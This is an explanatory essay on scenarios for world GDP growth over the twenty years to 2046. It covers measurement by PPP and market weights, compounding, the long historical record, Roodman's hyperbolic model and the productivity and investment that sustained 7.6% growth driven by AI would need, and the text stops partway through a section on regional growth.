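# World GDP growth over the next twenty years: scenarios from collapse to AI-driven acceleration

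## What world growth measures and what each growth rate would mean by 2046

World GDP, or gross world product, is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. It grows by about 3.2% a year after inflation. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projects the same rate for 2026. Views of the next twenty years vary far more than those for a single year ahead. Official forecasters expect growth to stay close to its present pace. Some people who study artificial intelligence expect it to push growth above 10% a year, while a great war or a disaster of similar size could leave the world producing less in 2046 than it does now. Because growth compounds, twenty years at 3.2% would nearly double output, while twenty years at 7.6% would more than quadruple it.

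### Real GDP

GDP counts only final goods and services to avoid double counting. The price of a loaf already includes the price of the flour, so statisticians count only the bread. *Gross Domestic Product*, an IMF primer by Callen, explains that they can reach the same total by adding up the value each producer adds to its inputs, the spending of final buyers, or the incomes that production generates. GDP also includes some output that isn't sold in a market, such as defence and state schooling.

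Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it rises when prices do. Statisticians remove the price changes with an index called the deflator to get real GDP, which tracks the quantity of output. World nominal GDP at market exchange rates rose from $111.6 trillion in 2024 to $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). That is an increase of 5.9%, but real growth, weighted at market exchange rates, was only 2.9%. Inflation and exchange-rate movements account for most of the difference.

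### How countries add up to a world rate

The IMF calculates the world's real GDP growth, which no office measures directly, by averaging the growth rates that countries measure in their own currencies. It weights each country by its share of world GDP. It does not publish an inflation-adjusted world total in dollars, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

The world growth rate depends on how each country's share of world GDP is measured. Market weights use GDP converted into dollars at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) weights use the rate at which money would buy the same goods in both countries. *Purchasing Power Parity* (Callen, 2018) gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a PPP rate of two dollars to the pound. Haircuts and other services that do not cross borders cost less in poor countries, so money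 buys more there than market rates suggest. For many emerging and developing countries, the two conversion rates differ by a factor of two to four. High-income countries made up 62% of world GDP in 2021 at market rates and 46% at PPP, according to Conversable Economist's *international comparisons with a ppp metric* (2024).

World growth is higher with PPP weights than with market exchange rates because PPP gives more weight to poorer countries, which have been growing faster. In 2025 advanced economies grew by 1.9% and emerging and developing economies by 4.4%. The IMF puts the advanced economies' PPP share of world GDP at 39.4%, and 0.394 × 1.9 + 0.606 × 4.4 gives 3.4%, the IMF's world rate for that year. High-income countries, a similar group, make up 62% of world GDP at market exchange rates. Using that share with the same growth rates gives a little under 2.9%.

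The IMF leads with the PPP rate and the World Bank with the market rate, so headlines mix the two methods. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecast world growth in 2026 at 2.5% on market weights and 2.9% on PPP weights. The IMF's October forecast, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), was 3.1%. That is 0.6 percentage points above the World Bank's market rate, and 0.4 points of the gap comes from the difference in weights.

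The World Bank also keeps its weights fixed at their 2010–19 averages, while the IMF updates its own. If advanced economies and emerging and developing economies each kept their 2025 growth rates for twenty years, the emerging and developing share of PPP output would rise from about 61% to 71%. With updated weights, that shift alone would raise world growth from 3.4% to 3.7%.

The 3.2% baseline is a PPP rate. In April 2026 the IMF projected that world GDP would grow in 2027 by 3.2% on PPP weights and by 2.6% on market weights. Over twenty years those rates would compound to 1.88 and 1.67 times today's output, although both cover the same national economies.

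Weights also determine how much one country's growth adds to world growth, which is important here because many studies of AI cover only the United States. The US accounted for 14.6% of world GDP at PPP in 2025, so an extra percentage point of US growth adds about 0.15 points to world growth. With market weights, it adds closer to a quarter of a point. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, which covers the price surveys behind PPP rates, shows North America's share of world GDP as nearly ten points larger at market rates than at PPP.

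Market rates suit trade and financial flows, but they fluctuate with the currency markets. PPP rates are steadier and better reflect the volume of goods people can buy. They are harder to measure because the price surveys take place only every few years, so statisticians have to estimate rates for the years in between and for countries that do not take part.

### Total growth and growth per person

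World output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. In the United Nations projections in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), the population grows from 8.30 billion in mid-2026 to 9.49 billion in mid-2046, an increase of 14%, or about 0.67% a year. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so population growth will add to world output growth throughout the next two decades, though by less each year.

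Dividing the growth factor for GDP by the growth factor for population gives growth per person. For the baseline, 1.032 / 1.0067 is about 1.025, so total growth of 3.2% means 2.5% per person. If total growth averages less than 0.67%, output per person falls even if the world economy expands.

### Five scenarios

The boundaries of the five scenarios are working definitions, not official ones, and they leave gaps between the scenarios. Average growth of 2% or 5% a year would not fit any of them.

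Collapse means a fall in world output of 10% or more that the world does not make up within a few years. The pandemic does not qualify, because output fell by 2.7% in 2020 on the IMF's PPP weights and more than recovered in 2021, when it rose by 6.7%. Collapse is an event, while the other scenarios are average growth rates, so a collapse may not be apparent from the twenty-year average. If output fell by a quarter in the first year and then grew by 3.2% a year, the world would need about nine years of growth to regain its old level. Yet output in 2046 would be 1.36 times today's, and growth over the twenty years would average 1.6% a year, just above the range for stagnation.

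Stagnation means average growth of 0 to 1.5% a year for two decades. At 1.5%, world output in 2046 would be 1.35 times today's. At zero, output would be unchanged, and output per person would be about an eighth lower because the population would have grown.

The baseline, near 3.2%, assumes that present trends and policies continue without a large break.

Sustained growth of 7.6% is a useful benchmark because it would triple output in fifteen years. The fastest world growth in any year from 1961 to 2024 was 6.6%, in 1964 (Trading Economics, 2026). The scenario would require average growth above that record for twenty years.

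Explosive growth means 30% a year or more. The table below includes 15% to represent the double-digit rates between the 7.6% benchmark and 30%.

### The arithmetic of compounding

If output grows at a constant rate *g*, written as a decimal, then

output after *n* years = output today × (1 + *g*)^*n*

and the time it takes to double is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 7.6%, ln 1.076 is 0.0733. Dividing ln 2, which is 0.693, by that figure gives a doubling time of about 9.5 years. Tripling uses ln 3, which is 1.099, and takes 15.0 years. After twenty years output is 1.076^20, or 4.33, times its starting level.

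| Growth of world GDP per year | Scenario | Years to double | Output in 2046 (2026 = 1) | Output per person in 2046 (2026 = 1) | Output per person in 2046, PPP dollars at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stagnation | 70 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 28,600 |
| 3.2% | Baseline | 22 | 1.88 | 1.64 | 44,100 |
| 7.6% | Sustained fast growth | 9.5 | 4.33 | 3.79 | 102,000 |
| 15% | Between fast and explosive | 5.0 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 384,000 |
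| 30% | Explosive | 2.6 | 190 | 166 | 4.5 million |

The dollar column starts from about $26,800 per person in 2026, which is the IMF's April projection of world output at PPP divided by the UN's population figure. The United States produced 14.6% of world output in 2025 with 4.3% of the world's people, or about 3.4 times the world average per person. Twenty years of growth at 7.6% would raise the world average above the current US level, while the baseline would take it less than halfway there.

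Near the bottom of the table, the multiples grow much faster than the rates. Doubling the growth rate from 15% to 30% makes the final output almost twelve times as large.

### A twenty-year average and a peak year

The table assumes the same growth rate every year. Most accounts of AI-driven growth instead describe an acceleration, in which case the growth rate in the fastest year is a poor guide to the average.

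Take a path on which the world grows by 3.2% a year for fifteen years and then by 5%, 8%, 13%, 20% and 30% in the last five. By 2046 growth is explosive. But output has risen by only 60% in the first fifteen years and has doubled in the last five, so it ends at 3.2 times today's level. The average is 6.0% a year, and the world finishes with less output than it would have had from a steady 7.6%. (The simple mean of the twenty rates is 6.2%. The compound rate, which the IMF uses for averages over several years, is the one that reproduces the final output.)

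If the same acceleration begins five years sooner and growth stays at 30% once it gets there, output in 2046 is about 10 times today's and average annual growth is 12.3%. A forecast that growth will reach 30% "by 2046" is therefore compatible with a twenty-year average above or below 7.6%, depending on when the acceleration starts and how long the fast growth lasts. Both paths match the baseline until 2036.

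### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can raise output once, which economists call a level effect, or raise the rate at which output grows, which they call a growth effect.

Suppose that AI makes the world's existing work 10% more productive and that firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth rises from 3.2% to about 4.2% for that decade and then returns to 3.2%. Output stays 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a level effect. Suppose instead that AI also speeds up the discovery of new methods, enough to add a further 10% in every later decade. Growth then stays at 4.2%, which is a growth effect. Output is the same in both cases through 2036, so no one could distinguish them from the first ten years of data. By 2046 output is 2.07 times today's with the level effect and 2.27 times with the growth effect. By 2066 the multiples are 3.9 and 5.2.

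Estimates of what AI adds to annual growth are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the increase lasts. In December 2026 the OECD said that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if people use it more widely and intensively. Xinhua's report of this range did not specify which countries it covers. If the increase applied to the whole world for all twenty years, growth of 3.2% would become 3.4% to 3.8%, and output in 2046 would be 1.95 to 2.11 times today's instead of 1.88. If it lasted only ten years, the gain in output would be about half as large.

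### What GDP leaves out

GDP covers production that people pay for, with a few exceptions, but not unpaid work in the home. In Callen's example, a baker's loaf adds to GDP if he sells it but not if he makes it for his family. When parents start paying for childcare that they used to provide themselves, GDP rises by the whole fee even though the children get no more care.

GDP counts the advertising on a search engine or chatbot and the subscriptions that some users buy, but not the value to people who use it for free. GDP can even fall when someone who used to pay a translator switches to a free chatbot.

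Quality improvements affect measured real growth through the deflator. Suppose a laptop costs $1,000 both this year and next, but next year's version does twice the work. If statisticians treat the two versions as the same product, they record no growth, whereas if they treat the change as a halving of the price, they record a doubling of real output. Statistics offices try to adjust for quality, but this is easier for a computer with a measurable speed than for a diagnosis or a lesson. When they miss improvements, they overstate inflation and understate real growth.

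What GDP covers also changes. Nigeria recently revised its national accounts to include parts of the digital and informal economy that earlier figures had missed. According to the IMF, the revision raised nominal GDP for 2019 by 40.8%, although Nigerians had produced no more than before.

Other omissions make growth look better than it is. GDP does not subtract pollution, lost leisure or the depletion of natural resources, and it counts money spent on cleaning up damage as output. It also doesn't show who receives the income, so the world average could rise a lot while most people gain nothing. GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the wear on buildings and machines. If a boom relied on short-lived equipment, much of its output would go to replacing that equipment, and the amount left for people to consume would grow more slowly than GDP.

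## The historical record of fast and slow growth

Governments began to measure GDP only in the twentieth century. Economic historians estimate it for earlier times, and the further back they go, the more they depend on rough population figures and an assumed subsistence income. But the broad pattern is clear. World output hardly grew for thousands of years, then grew at a rising rate until the 1960s, and has grown more slowly since.

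### World output since 10,000 BCE

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman assembled estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The series starts with about 4 million people, each living on $400 a year in 1990 PPP dollars, the historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence. That puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, compared with $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019.

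Up to 1820, growth averaged about 0.05% a year, which doubles output every 1,300 years. From 1820 to 2019 it averaged 2.3%, which doubles output every 30 years. The most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

The growth rate also rose more and more quickly. Tom Davidson notes in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Roodman also worked, that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Total output was already above its earlier trend between 1700 and 1820. Some countries had periods of rising income before 1820, but the world economy as a whole accelerated only after that date, according to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which describes the latest revision of Maddison's data.

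The early figures are very uncertain. The technical paper behind Roodman's series, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), uses error margins of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. For many dates before 1500, Roodman had only population estimates, so he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off. In Maddison's figures, world income per person falls from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, while in a series by the economist Brad De Long it rises from $404 to $494. Estimates of early incomes also depend on which year's prices researchers use to compare countries. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*,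 by Bolt and van Zanden, examines this problem for three sets of benchmark prices.

None of this changes the main finding. Doubling Roodman's estimate for 10,000 BCE would alter average annual growth up to 1820 by less than 0.01 percentage points.

### The post-war peak and the slowdown

The World Bank's annual growth figures begin in 1961 and use market exchange rates. World output grew by an average of 5.3% a year from 1961 to 1969. I calculated that rate from two World Bank series republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on its data service, FRED, *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Population Growth for World*. In these series, growth was highest in 1964, when output per person rose by 4.4% and population by 2.1%, for total growth of 6.6% (1.044 × 1.021 = 1.066).

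World GDP growth averaged 3.46% from 1961 to 2024, according to Trading Economics. From 1970 to 2024 it averaged about 3.2%, and in both 2023 and 2024 it was 2.9%. The baseline is also 3.2%, but this is a coincidence because the baseline uses PPP weights. On market weights, the IMF projects growth of 2.6% for 2027, half the rate of the 1960s.

Slower population growth accounts for about one percentage point of the slowdown, since the world's population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s and grows by about 1% now. The pandemic also pulled down the recent average. In 2024, Macrobond's *The sluggish 2020s extend a multi-decade plateau in global growth* ranked the 2020s as the weakest decade since 1960, with the 1990s only slightly better. Average growth in every decade on record was still well above 1.5%, the upper limit for stagnation.

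No single year has reached 7.6% either. The rebound of 2021 came closest, but it followed the slump of 2020, and growth over the two years averaged 1.9% a year on the IMF's PPP weights. Comparing total GDP growth also makes the 7.6% scenario look closer to past experience than it is, because population growth added two percentage points in 1964 and will add only about 0.67 a year over the next two decades. Output per person would have to rise by 6.9% a year, compared with 4.4% in 1964.

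### Countries that grew by 7% for a generation

Individual economies have sustained faster growth than the world as a whole has. In 2008 the Growth Commission, a panel led by the Nobel laureate Michael Spence and supported by the World Bank and several governments, identified thirteen economies that had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or more since the Second World War. Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008) lists them as Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. Growth of 7% a year for 25 years multiplies output by 5.4.

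All thirteen began well behind the richest countries, so their firms could adopt machines and methods that others had already paid to develop. They also sold to a world market much larger than their own, and they invested heavily. Asian Century Institute's *Asia's growth miracle* reports that the commission put the necessary investment rate at 25% of GDP or more, about a third of it public spending on infrastructure, education and training. The commission thought that even with good growth, a poor country needs at least fifty years to reach an advanced income level.

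The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank and the IMF, pointed out that the commission had chosen to study only successes. This weakens the case for the policies it drew from them, because a country that invested 25% of its GDP, courted exporters and still grew slowly would have been left out. The thirteen cases therefore cannot show how often the same policies fail. The count is more useful as a base rate. About one in fifteen of the world's roughly two hundred economies grew 7% a year for a generation.

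The world can't repeat the feat in the same way, because it has no richer economies to copy and no outside customers to sell to. Poor countries can still catch up with rich ones, which raises the world average, but only until the gap closes. If every other country reached today's US output per person by 2046 while US output per person stayed the same, world output per person would rise 3.4-fold. Total output would grow by about 7.0% a year, still short of 7.6%. For the world to grow faster than that, the leading economies, which have no richer countries to copy, would have to grow much faster too.

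### Regression to the mean

Fast growth seldom lasts. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, tested how well a country's growth per person in one decade predicts its growth in the next. Using data on up to 142 countries since 1950, they found correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 between consecutive decades, which means past growth explained only 6% to 13% of the variation in later growth. The correlation was close to zero for decades separated by twenty years.

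Growth rates regress to the mean, which means that unusually fast or slow growth tends to be followed by more ordinary growth. The estimates imply that a country keeps only about three tenths of its lead over average growth from one decade to the next. A country that grows five percentage points faster than average in one decade would be expected to grow about 1.5 points faster than average in the next.

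Pritchett and Summers also divided each country's history into episodes of at least eight years, separated by marked changes in growth. They found 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year. Their median length was nine years, one year above the minimum. Of the 21 that had ended by 2010, 19 were followed by slower growth, and median growth in the next episode was 2.1%, about the world average.

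| Economy | Fast episode | Growth per person during it | Growth per person in the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon | 1968–76 | 9.3% | −2.7% |
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Singapore | 1968–80 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| China | 1977–91 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Greece | 1960–73 | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Ireland | 1987–2002 | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–82 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
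| South Korea | 1982–91 | 8.4% | 4.4% |

China and South Korea are the only two countries where an episode of fast growth led to a faster one. By 2010, growth per person in China had stayed above 6% for 33 years, longer than in any other country in the data. Taiwan's run lasted 32 years and South Korea's lasted 29.

In 2014 many forecasters expected China to keep growing at about 7%. Pritchett and Summers's regressions, which treat China like any other country, predicted growth of 5.0% per person for the decade to 2023 and 3.3% for the decade after. China's growth has since slowed to about 5% in 2025, and the IMF projects 4.5% for 2026, which is still faster than the regressions implied. (China's population is roughly constant, so total and per-person growth are close.)

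The two economists then calculated how fast the world would grow if China and India kept their 2000–2010 growth rates, nearly 10% and 6% per person, for another twenty years and the rest of the world grew by 2%. At market exchange rates, world growth came to 3.5% in the first decade and 4.45% in the second, compared with 2.5% and 2.3% with ordinary regression to the mean. Even with such rapid growth in the two most populous countries, world growth would have stayed more than three percentage points below 7.6%.

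Slow growth also reverts to the average, and more completely than fast growth does. Between 1980 and 2011, countries growing faster than average kept about 44% of their lead over the following decade, while countries growing more slowly kept only 7% of their shortfall. Brazil is one exception. Its output per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. For the whole world to stagnate that long, many large economies would have to stall at the same time.

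These results describe how countries move around a world average. They contain no information about whether the average itself will shift, and it has shifted a great deal over the past few centuries.

### Roodman's hyperbolic curve

Roodman used his twelve-thousand-year series to model that shift. In his equation the growth rate of world output is proportional to output raised to a fixed power:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

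where *Y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants that he estimates from the data. If *B* is zero, growth is constant. If *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

Each doubling then takes only 68% as long as the one before. If one takes 10 years, the next takes 6.8 and the one after that 4.7. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 32 years, so mathematically, output becomes infinite on a definite date. This growth is called hyperbolic. It differs from exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant and output never becomes infinite.

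Roodman's full model adds random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can delay or hasten the take-off by centuries. He used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories. Starting from output in 2019, the median path diverges in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never diverges is almost zero. Without the shocks, the growth rate is 1/(*B* × the number of years left before the divergence). If output diverges in 2047, growth passes 30% a year in about 2041, and output in 2046 is about 250 times its 2026 level.

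A simple equation fits the long record surprisingly well. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the equation's simulated paths, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small fluctuations around a longer upward trend. Errors in the ancient data make little difference to the projected date. When Roodman shifted all the estimates down or up by their error margins, the median moved only to 2050 or 2043. His statistical tests also reject constant growth as a description of the whole period.

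The fit is much worse for recent times, which matter most for a twenty-year forecast. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and checking where actual output fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, because the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted. From 1960 the percentiles fall with every observation, and the four since 1990 are all low. If the model were right, the percentiles would scatter evenly instead of forming runs of high and low values.

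By a rough calculation, the world economy should have grown by about 8% in 2025 if it were on a curve that diverges in 2047, but it grew by 3.4%. The predicted date also moves later as new data are added. The median divergence date was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so over those 19 years the predicted divergence went from 31 years away to 28.

The equation has failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to two thousand years of world population and predicted, evidently in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The UN projects about 8.3 billion people in mid-2026. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since halved because families in richer societies chose to have fewer children.

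Davidson's Open Philanthropy report gives the same change in family size as the main reason to distrust Roodman's curve for output. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke after about 1880, when extra output in the leading economies stopped leading to more births. Roodman fitted the curve to a period when the loop mostly held, so the curve overstates growth when the loop is broken. Davidson adds that AI could restore the loop if machines could do the work that additional people would have done.

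Roodman does not believe output will become infinite either, because new methods take time to spread and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy and natural resources. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources faster than they renew, and output rises sharply, then collapses to almost nothing. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either accelerate or collapse.

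### Steady growth at the frontier

The strongest evidence against a coming acceleration is the growth record of the United States, which is usually used to represent the technological frontier, where firms cannot grow by copying more advanced economies. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

Growth in the leading countries was so steady that old data could produce very accurate forecasts. Pritchett and Summers take Denmark's growth rate between 1890 and 1916, 1.9% a year, and project it forward to 2010. The projection gives an income per person of $23,212 in constant dollars, compared with an actual figure of $23,513.

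Hindsight makes such forecasts look easier than they were, because a country counts as a leader today only if it kept growing. Argentina in 1890 was about as rich as France or Germany, and the same method would have failed there. Still, the American record is hard to dismiss. Electricity, the car, antibiotics and the computer all arrived during those 150 years, and none clearly and lastingly raised growth per person above 2%. Perhaps each new technology was needed just to keep growth from falling as the gains from older ones faded. If AI is another technology of that sort, it could transform many industries without changing the growth rate.

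Steady growth at the frontier is compatible with the long acceleration of world output because world growth also includes catch-up by poorer countries and population growth. In the 3.2% baseline, the frontier contributes very roughly 2 percentage points, catch-up 0.5 and population 0.7. Catch-up and population helped raise world growth in the twentieth century while frontier growth held steady, but neither can grow without limit.

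### What extrapolation can and cannot show

Extrapolated growth depends mostly on the period the forecaster chooses. World data since 1970 imply growth of about 3% a year, while the twelve-thousand-year series implies explosive growth before mid-century.

The same long history can support very different odds. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations in the past 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two accelerations in 500 twenty-year spans imply a 0.4% chance of another in any one span. Roodman's fitted curve puts the chance of divergence by 2046 at nearly one half. The simple count doesn't reflect how much shorter the intervals between accelerations have become, and the curve's estimate depends on the old pattern continuing, though the data since 1990 suggest it has not.

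Davidson would give some weight to both the steady trend and the accelerating one. He favours the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives more weight to the accelerating one over longer horizons. He was writing about the period to 2100. For a forecast to 2046, his reasoning points to growth near the baseline, with a smaller but real chance of a break from it.

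The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Roodman reviews, modelled the same history in 2000 as a series of growth modes rather than a smooth curve. Each mode has its own steady growth rate, far faster than the last. Hanson suggested that output in the next mode could double in a matter of days. If he is right, fifty years of steady growth are no evidence against a jump, since growth is steady within every mode. But history contains only a handful of modes, too few to predict with any confidence when the next will begin.

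Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will persist. Von Foerster's curve failed because parents changed their behaviour, which he could not have predicted from two thousand years of population totals. Extrapolating the steady 2% growth at the frontier carries the same risk, because it comes from an economy in which people do the research and most of the work. The long American record would remain a good guide to future growth if AI only helped people do the same jobs somewhat faster, but it would be a poor guide if AI took over much of the research and other work.

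Roodman's model has acceleration built in, yet when he fitted it to data up to 1700, 95% of the simulated paths fell below the output the world reached in 1820. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed constant growth would have missed by more. Even a longer record of output could not have told that forecaster about the steam engine or what people would do with it.

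## What sustained growth of 7.6% would require

Growth accounting divides world growth into the parts that come from more work, more capital and better use of both. Working backwards from 7.6% gives the productivity growth the world would need. Similar arithmetic gives the required investment, energy and mix of fast-growing countries.

### Growth accounting

Economists usually relate output to its inputs with an equation called the Cobb–Douglas production function:

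*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (buildings, machines, roads and software), *L* is labour, and *α* is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital. *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), which people usually read as technology and efficiency. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes approximately

growth of *Y* = growth of *A* + *α* × growth of *K* + (1 − *α*) × growth of *L*

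With a capital share of 0.4, 1% more capital raises output by 0.4%, and 1% more labour raises it by 0.6%. Researchers have data on everything in the equation except *A*, so they calculate TFP growth as the remainder. That remainder also includes any errors in the other figures.

The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes these accounts for most of the world. The table's figures come from its *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025), which uses PPP weights. The last row, for growth of 7.6%, is an addition to that data. The parts do not always sum to the total because of rounding.

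| Economy and period | Output growth per year (%) | From labour, including skills (points) | From capital (points) | From TFP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2000–07 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| World, 2011–19 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| World, 2024 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Advanced economies, 2024 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Emerging and developing economies, 2024 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
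| China, 2000–07 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| China, 2024 | 4.9 | −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| World at 7.6% on a balanced path | 7.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

### Productivity

The last row assumes that employment grows by 0.7% a year, about as fast as the population, and that the capital share is 0.4. Output per worker then has to rise by about 6.9% a year. The row also assumes a balanced path, on which capital grows at the same rate as output. Putting 7.6% in for both gives

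TFP growth = (1 − 0.4) × (7.6% − 0.7%) = 4.1%

At that rate TFP would be 2.25 times as high after twenty years. At 0.8% a year, the same increase would take a century.

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) projects that global TFP growth will average 0.8% in the 2020s without a major technological shift, down from 1.4% in the 2000s and 1.1% in the 2010s. Its estimates for those earlier decades are higher than The Conference Board's, partly because they measure potential TFP, which leaves out booms and slumps. On either measure, TFP would have to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

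Past technologies have added much less than the missing 3.3 percentage points. The World Bank cites estimates that electrification may have added about 0.9 points a year to productivity growth in Europe, and that computers and the internet added about 0.5 points in the United States. Its most optimistic scenario for AI, which it calls transformative, repeats the strongest decade of productivity growth in the historical record and puts world TFP growth at 2.7%. On a balanced path with the same inputs as before, that would produce output growth of 0.7 + 2.7 / 0.6, or 5.2% a year. (Dividing by 0.6 allows for the extra capital that people can build when output is higher. The World Bank's own exercise leaves this out, so its growth rates are lower.)

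In The Conference Board's data, TFP grew faster than 4.1% a year in seventeen economies from 2000 to 2007. Twelve were former Soviet republics recovering from the collapse of the 1990s, and several of the seventeen were selling oil or gas at rising prices. Between 2011 and 2019, only Tajikistan's TFP grew that fast. China's TFP grew by 2.1% a year during its fastest recent expansion, about half of what the world would need.

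The required rate depends heavily on the capital share:

| Capital share | TFP growth needed if employment grows 0.3% a year | If employment grows 0.7% | If employment grows 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.1% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.4 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The World Bank assumes a capital share of one third for Europe and the United States when it converts estimates of labour productivity into TFP, but the Conference Board's figures imply a higher share. In 2024 hours worked in the United States rose by 1.0% and contributed 0.6 points to growth, so labour's share was about 0.6 and capital's about 0.4. In India hours rose by 4.1% and contributed 2.1 points, so the capital share was about 0.5. A world figure between 0.4 and 0.5 seems reasonable, which would require TFP growth of 3.5% to 4.1%. Automation could raise the capital share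 further, and at 0.6 the World Bank's transformative scenario would come close to 7.6% growth.

Employment growth matters less. The Conference Board forecast that employment would grow by 1.0% worldwide in 2025, faster than the 0.7% assumed here, but it grows fastest where workers produce least. In sub-Saharan Africa employment has been rising by 3% a year, and an hour of work there produces 7% as much as an hour in the United States. Weighted by what workers produce, labour input is growing by perhaps 0.5% a year. Better education and skills have been adding about 0.2 percentage points to world growth, and if that continued, the required TFP growth would fall from 4.1% to 3.9%.

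### Investment

Investment has to replace the capital that wears out and add enough new capital to keep up with output. If capital is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, the share of output that the world must invest is

(growth rate + 5%) × 3

The formula gives 24.6% at 3.2% growth and 37.8% at 7.6% growth. The increase of 13 percentage points equals about $15.6 trillion a year at the 2025 level of world GDP.

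The world now invests roughly a quarter of its output, which matches the first figure. China's investment rate peaked at a little under half of GDP around 2011, so a rate of 38% is possible for a large economy. But China could copy richer economies, and its savings were unusually high. A single country can also borrow abroad to invest more than it saves, as South Korea did in its early decades of fast growth. The world as a whole cannot, so it would have to save 38% of its income.

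Neither the capital–output ratio of 3 nor the depreciation rate of 5% is known precisely, but together they have to match today's investment rate of about a quarter of output, which limits how much the required rate could differ. With a capital–output ratio of 2.5, depreciation would have to be about 6.6% to match today's rate, and growth of 7.6% would require investment of 36%. With a ratio of 3.5 and depreciation of 3.8%, it would require 40%. A change in the type of capital would matter more, because computer chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings. If a shift towards such equipment raised average depreciation to 8%, the world would have to invest 47% of its output, about the same share as China did at its peak.

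Raising the investment rate at once from 25% to 38% would leave 17% less output for households and governments to consume. With output growing at 7.6%, consumption would regain its old level in under three years and overtake the baseline in about five. After twenty years, consumption would be 3.6 times today's level, compared with 1.9 times in the baseline. If the fast growth did not arrive, the world would have given up consumption for capital that it could not use well.

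The world could also grow by 7.6% a year with investment still at 24.6% of output, but capital would then grow more slowly than output. Over twenty years, the ratio of capital to annual output would fall from three to about two, and TFP would have to grow by about 4.9% a year instead of 4.1% to make up the difference.

Investment cannot replace productivity growth in the same way. With TFP growth of 0.8%, the accounting equation requires capital to grow by 16% a year for output to grow by 7.6%. Investment would start at 63% of output and exceed total output in the seventh year. The underlying problem is diminishing returns. Each additional unit of capital adds less output than the one before, so an economy grows quickly while it is short of capital and slows as it approaches its long-run level (Liu and McKibbin, 2025, *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*). For example, China's annual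 output growth fell from 10.0% in 2000–07 to 7.1% in 2011–19, as capital's contribution fell from 7.2 to 6.2 points and TFP growth fell from 2.1% to 0.9%.

World growth already depends on capital growing faster than output. If capital grew only as fast as output, TFP growth of 0.7% and the 0.2 points from skills would support output growth of about 2.2% a year, one percentage point below the baseline.

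### Which countries would have to grow

Advanced economies produce about 40% of world output at PPP. If they grew by 5% a year, the other economies would have to grow by

(7.6% − 0.4 × 5%) / 0.6 = 9.3%

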